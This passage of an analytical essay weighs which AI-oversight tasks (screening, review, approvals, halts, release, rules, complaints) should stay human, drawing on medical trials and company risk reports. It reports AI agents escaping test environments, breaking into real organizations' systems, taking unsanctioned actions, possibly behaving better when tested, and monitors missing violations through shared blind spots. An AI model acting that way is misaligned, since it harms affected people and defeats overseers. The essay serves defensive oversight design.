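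An institution can also collect human and machine opinions separately and combine them by a fixed method. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI models, because humans and AI tended to make different mistakes. Nobody has to decide whether to overrule the machine, so the usual faults of reviewers matter less.

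The best practical evidence supports dividing the work between humans and machines. In MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. It mainly showed radiologists where to look hardest, rather than giving them a finished diagnosis to approve.

In the early results, screening with the AI found more cancers with far fewer readings, but some of the extra cancers might have been harmless. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors find between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The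 difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with the AI. Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, while the usual method caught 73.8%, and both correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results in experiments where humans and AI handled different parts of a task. That pattern is only suggestive, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

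MASAI had no group in which the AI cleared lower-risk mammograms alone, so it doesn't show that the single radiologist who read them was necessary. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, which was within the trial's margin for counting as no worse. If Sweden's shortage of radiologists gets worse, the next thing to test is whether a radiologist still needs to read the mammograms that the AI rates as lowest-risk.

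## Which AI oversight roles should stay human

Companies that run AI agents have to decide, much as hospitals do, which checks to leave to people. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Overseeing one involves several jobs, and a person may be good at some and useless at others. Suppose a company has an agent rewrite its billing software overnight. The oversight divides into seven tasks:

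- *Screening its actions.* An overseer checks each command as the agent runs it, in case it tries to open a file of passwords, for example.
- *Reviewing its work.* In the morning, an overseer reads the new software and decides whether to use it.
- *Approving a risky step.* The agent stops to ask whether it may delete ten years of old invoices.
- *Deciding on release.* Before the company could buy the model, its developer had to decide whether it was safe enough to sell.
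- *Ordering a halt.* If the agent starts copying customers' bank details to another computer, an overseer has to stop it.
- *Setting the rules.* Somebody has to say what counts as a violation and how much risk is acceptable.
- *Hearing complaints.* A customer whom the new software has charged twice wants her money back.

### Who does these tasks now

At OpenAI, AI does most of the screening. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. The most serious alerts go to human staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing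 power as the activity it covers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also relies on machines. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring that examines staff use of the models after the fact, as well as filters and code reviews that can block a harmful change. The code under review is now mostly written by Claude, which wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

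People still approve many risky steps, but software increasingly chooses which ones they see. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's employees must generally use the company's coding agent with Auto-Review, a tool that sends actions that look dangerous back to the employee. Without such a filter, people mostly say yes; in March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether its staff are careless, a company would have to slip in some requests that they ought to refuse.

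People decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them, and its risk report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

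Both people and machines can order a halt. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it stops the job automatically. This safeguard matters because people can be slow. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. That is much longer than the 30-minute rule allows, though the alert may not have been serious enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI has since introduced a system that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but it doesn't shorten the time a person takes to decide whether to give that order.

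Companies largely write their own rules, although OpenAI has asked for outside ones. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

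The arrangements for complaints seem the least developed. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Anthropic has notified organizations whose systems its models entered without permission. In both cases, the company has to notice the harm and decide to tell the victim, so neither arrangement can replace a hearing that the victim can demand.

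### How well the monitoring works

Outsiders know little about how much the monitoring misses. One assessment comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

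The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

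Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing. These limits make the review's reassurances less convincing than its criticisms. A company is unlikely to make its own monitoring sound worse than it is, so weaknesses that appear even in its own description are probably real.

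Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of what automated searches can miss. The company used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Only while preparing material for METR did Anthropic discover that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious.

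### How overseeing AI differs from umpiring

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If they recognized the tests, an AI overseer's good test results may not carry over to its actual work.

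Baseball can also check every umpire's call against camera data by the next morning. A company can count the violations its overseer caught but not the ones nobody noticed, so, like a bail court, it has no complete ground truth.

An AI overseer may be very similar to the AI it oversees, whereas the cameras that track pitches have nothing in common with the pitcher. Developers often use their own models as monitors, and models trained on similar data by similar methods may misjudge the same things. If training has led an agent to treat a certain kind of data theft as acceptable, a monitor with the same training may not flag it.

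Finally, some errors are permanent. A wrong strike call can make a team lose a game, but nobody can recall stolen data once strangers have copied it. Even tests can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Checking actions one at a time may not be enough. OpenAI observed with one of its own models that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

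### A blind spot that the overseer shares

A hypothetical example shows why a less accurate human overseer may still be worth having. Suppose agents commit 10,000 violations, and the AI overseer can't recognize 100 of them because it shares the agents' flaw. The AI catches 96% of the other 9,900 and none of those 100. A human overseer catches 70% of each kind. Suppose also that missing one of the 100 does 100 times as much harm as missing any other violation.

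| Overseer | Ordinary violations missed | Blind-spot violations missed | Total missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 396 | 100 | 496 | 396 + 10,000 = 10,396 |
| Human alone | 2,970 | 30 | 3,000 | 2,970 + 3,000 = 5,970 |
| Both | about 119 | 30 | about 149 | about 3,119 |

The human misses six times as many violations as the AI, but the human's misses do less harm in total. This result depends on how harmful the blind-spot violations are. If each does *w* units of harm, the AI's misses do 396 + 100*w* units and the human's do 2,970 + 30*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is about 37, and below that the AI is the better choice if the company can have only one.

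Using both the human and the AI is best at any value of *w*, because each can catch violations the other misses. Adding the human to the AI saves about 7,277, of which 7,000 comes from the 100 violations in the blind spot and only 277 from the other 9,900.

The figure for both overseers assumes that their errors are independent, so the human still catches 70% of whatever the AI misses. For ordinary violations, this assumption hardly matters, because even if she missed all 396 that the AI missed, the cost would rise only to 3,396. But she is almost no use if she shares the AI's blind spot, perhaps because she reads the AI's summaries instead of the agents' actual commands. The cost then rises to about 10,119.

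It also assumes she has time to look at everything. If she tires and her catch rate falls to 40%, the cost doubles to about 6,238. It is worse if she sees only what the AI flags, which is roughly how OpenAI's alerts reach its staff, because she then never sees the 100 violations in the AI's blind spot.

The remedy is to have people check some of what the AI lets through. Suppose they read a random 5% of it. They would catch each blind-spot violation with a probability of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, or three or four of the 100. That hardly lowers the cost, but the chance of catching at least one is

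1 − 0.965¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%,

and one may be enough to reveal the blind spot, so that engineers can fix the monitor. If they can read only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 7%. A company with so many records would have to choose what to read by some method other than chance, such as concentrating on agents that have access to valuable data.

The example leaves out false alarms, and a reviewer who stops many harmless actions can do more harm than good, as the override formula showed. The example also doesn't prove that the second overseer has to be human. Another AI that caught 70% of each kind and made independent errors would do just as well, and it wouldn't get tired. But it is currently hard to know whether two language models make independent errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output.

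### The case against human overseers

The most obvious objection is volume. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per record, a person would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, to review those 9.2 million, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and no team of people could have followed them all.

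People also get tired and are prone to automation bias. A 70% catch rate may be too high an estimate for someone in the sixth hour of approving requests that are nearly all harmless.

The most serious objection to human oversight is that the overseer may understand less than the AI. An engineer can read every line of a program and still not see why it is dangerous. She can ask an AI to explain it, but then she may repeat the AI's mistakes and lose the independence that was the main reason to have her there. The problem gets worse as models improve. OpenAI expects them to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

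These objections rule out having a person read everything. They are weaker against having people read a sample, and they hardly apply to jobs such as deciding how much risk is acceptable, where there is little to read and usually plenty of time.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how common this view is.

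Supporters of handing control to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, and refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said in a February interview that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

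Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning," saying they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

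Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. Suppose a hospital's AI decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. It is completing a task, but it is also choosing whether to favor the younger patient or the sicker one, unless people have already made that choice. The comparison with cars has the same weakness. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so statistics can settle which driver to prefer, but not which patient should get the bed.

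People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand what is happening in finance, politics or science. Keeping a human in the job wouldn't help much if she no longer understood what she was approving.

Pope Leo XIV had taken a firmer position a few weeks earlier, on October 30, when he told AI scientists at the Vatican that "certain decisions must never be delegated," as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He added that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight." This second demand is weaker, because a machine could decide while a person oversaw it. But a person who merely signs off on the machine's decisions would not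 meet it, because the oversight must be "effective" and "informed."

The two men disagree most clearly about the use of force. In the official text of *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Leo XIV (2026) urges governments to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His prediction about an arms race could be right even if everyone would be better off under a ban.

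### Five questions to ask about each task

Five questions help to decide which tasks need a human:

1. *Is there a checkable answer?* If there is, a company can measure which overseer is more accurate, as baseball does with umpires.
2. *Are the overseer's errors independent?* An overseer that makes the same mistakes as the AI adds little, however accurate it is on average.
3. *Can the decision be undone?* If it can, errors are cheaper and a fast machine is more attractive.
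4. *Does the task set aims or find facts?* A better forecaster has a good claim to find facts, but setting aims for other people takes authority.
5. *Can a human follow it in time?* If she can't, she will get the blame for decisions she didn't really make.

| Task | Checkable answer? | Independent errors? | Can be undone? | Aims or facts? | Human in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening actions | Usually | Not if a similar model screens | Usually | Facts | No |
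| Reviewing work | Partly | Not if a similar model reviews | Yes, until someone uses it | Mostly facts | Sometimes |
| Approving a risky step | Sometimes | Yes, if a person looks for herself | Often not | Both | Yes, if requests are few |
| Ordering a halt | Often only later | Yes, if the alarm is simple | A halt can, but a missed one may not | Facts, then a weighing of costs | Often not |
| Deciding on release | Only later | More likely with outside reviewers | Partly | Both | Yes |
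| Setting the rules | No | Hard to define | Yes, but slowly | Aims | Yes |
| Hearing complaints | Often | Yes, if the reviewer is an outsider | Usually | Both | Yes |

### Tasks that machines should mostly do

Machines should screen agents' actions because there are too many for people to check, and most violations are matters of fact, such as opening a file without permission. People should still audit the screening by reading samples of the actions the monitor passed and planting violations to see whether it catches them. The company should also use at least one monitor from another developer, or a simple alarm that doesn't depend on a language model.

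The strongest objection is that the worst violations are the most likely to fall in a shared blind spot, where a small sample could easily miss them. Auditing can't fully solve this problem. Limiting what an agent can access is better protection, because violations nobody notices then do little damage. After its models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began training its most advanced models without internet access. Agents need more access than that to be useful at work, so the objection is strongest for deployed models.

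People and machines should share the review of finished work, with machines doing most of it. A machine can test a new billing program on a million old invoices and compare the totals. People should read the parts where an error would be serious or hard to notice, such as the code that controls access to customers' bank details. They should also read every change to the system that monitors AI agents, because an agent that weakened it could hide what it did afterwards.

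A reviewer who understands the code less well than the AI may just approve it, and paying her to read more code won't prevent that. A company can require the agent to write code in small pieces that an engineer can follow, and reject any piece she can't explain. This slows the work and may lower its quality. The tradeoff is probably worth it for the monitoring system, but may not be for a screen layout.

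### Tasks to divide by what is at stake

A person should approve any step by an AI agent that can't be undone, and a machine can approve the rest. For example, deleting a company's invoices needs a person's approval if there is no backup, but not if the company can restore them in a minute. The approver should see the actual command and the files it affects, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its plan.

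The 93% approval rate is the best evidence against this arrangement. If people say yes to nearly everything, they may be slowing the work down without making it safer. The remedy is to ask them less often. An agent that asks 200 times in an eight-hour day leaves its overseer 2.4 minutes for each request, even if she does nothing else. If it asks five times, she can spend ten minutes on each and still do her own job. The company would have to test, again with planted cases, whether the filter that reduces the requests also removes dangerous ones.

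Halts call for a different division. Either a person or a machine should be able to stop an agent, but only a person should be able to restart it. The reason is that a mistaken halt usually costs much less than a missed one. If a halt costs *C*, the harm it would prevent is *H*, and the chance that the alarm is real is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*H*.

If stopping a training run wastes $50,000 and a violation would cost $50 million, the machine should stop the run whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 0.1%. A person who waits until she is fairly sure will stop it far too late. Restarting is less urgent and needs more judgment, so people should make that decision. After the July break-in, OpenAI's staff examined the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

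But at a chance of 0.1%, 999 out of 1,000 halts would be for nothing, and staff tired of interruptions may quietly raise the threshold or switch the alarm off. Requiring a senior person to sign any change to the threshold would make that harder. A sudden stop can also be dangerous. If an agent is managing a hospital's oxygen supply, the halt must hand the controls to a person or to a simple backup system, which has to be built in advance.

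### Tasks that should stay human

People should decide whether to release a model. Machines can estimate how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon, but the decision also depends on how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it. People usually have time to think before they decide. After release, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo harm already done or take back a model that people have downloaded.

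The people who now decide whether to release a model work for companies that profit from releasing it, and they may judge their own safeguards too kindly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a reason to give outsiders a say, but not to let an AI decide, since the same company would have trained it. Outsiders can already do some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But an evaluator can't stop a release if the company can veto its review. Only a government or a body with legal powers could stop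 one.

The case for keeping a role human is strongest for setting the rules, because that is mostly a matter of choosing aims. AI can draft rules, find contradictions in them and predict their effects. People with authority should choose among the drafts, and those people should answer to voters when the rules affect the public. OpenAI itself wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

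Supporters of a handover would say that a superintelligent AI could write better rules, and that people would die if we insisted on worse ones. Part of the answer is that "better" needs a standard, and choosing the standard is itself a way of setting the rules. But the objection still has force when people agree on the standard. If everyone agrees that a laboratory's rules should prevent deadly leaks, and an AI's draft would prevent more of them than the committee's, the committee should adopt the AI's draft unless it has a good reason not to. It should keep the power to change or withdraw the rules later, and understand them well enough to know when to do so. Where people disagree about the aims, being cleverer doesn't give the AI a right to settle the matter for them. Keeping the choice human may then mean worse rules for a while, which is a real drawback.

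A person who doesn't work for the company should have the final say on complaints. A machine can sort them and grant the clear ones, so the customer whom the billing software charged twice could get her refund within minutes. If the machine would refuse a complaint, a person should review it, because the facts may be in dispute and an AI from the same developer might repeat the original mistake. The customer may also be asking for something no rule provides, such as compensation for the rent payment that bounced because of the double charge. Pope Leo warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity," and his objection applies here too.

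The strongest objection is again volume. A product with a billion users could produce more refusals than any office could read, and reviewers might spend only a second on each, like the doctors who signed Cigna's denials. The developer could pay for the reviews, which would make a model more expensive to run if it caused many complaints. An outside body could also test the reviewers on old complaints with known answers. If the reviewers did no better than an independent machine on questions of fact, the machine should settle those questions, and the reviewers could spend their time on complaints the rules didn't foresee.
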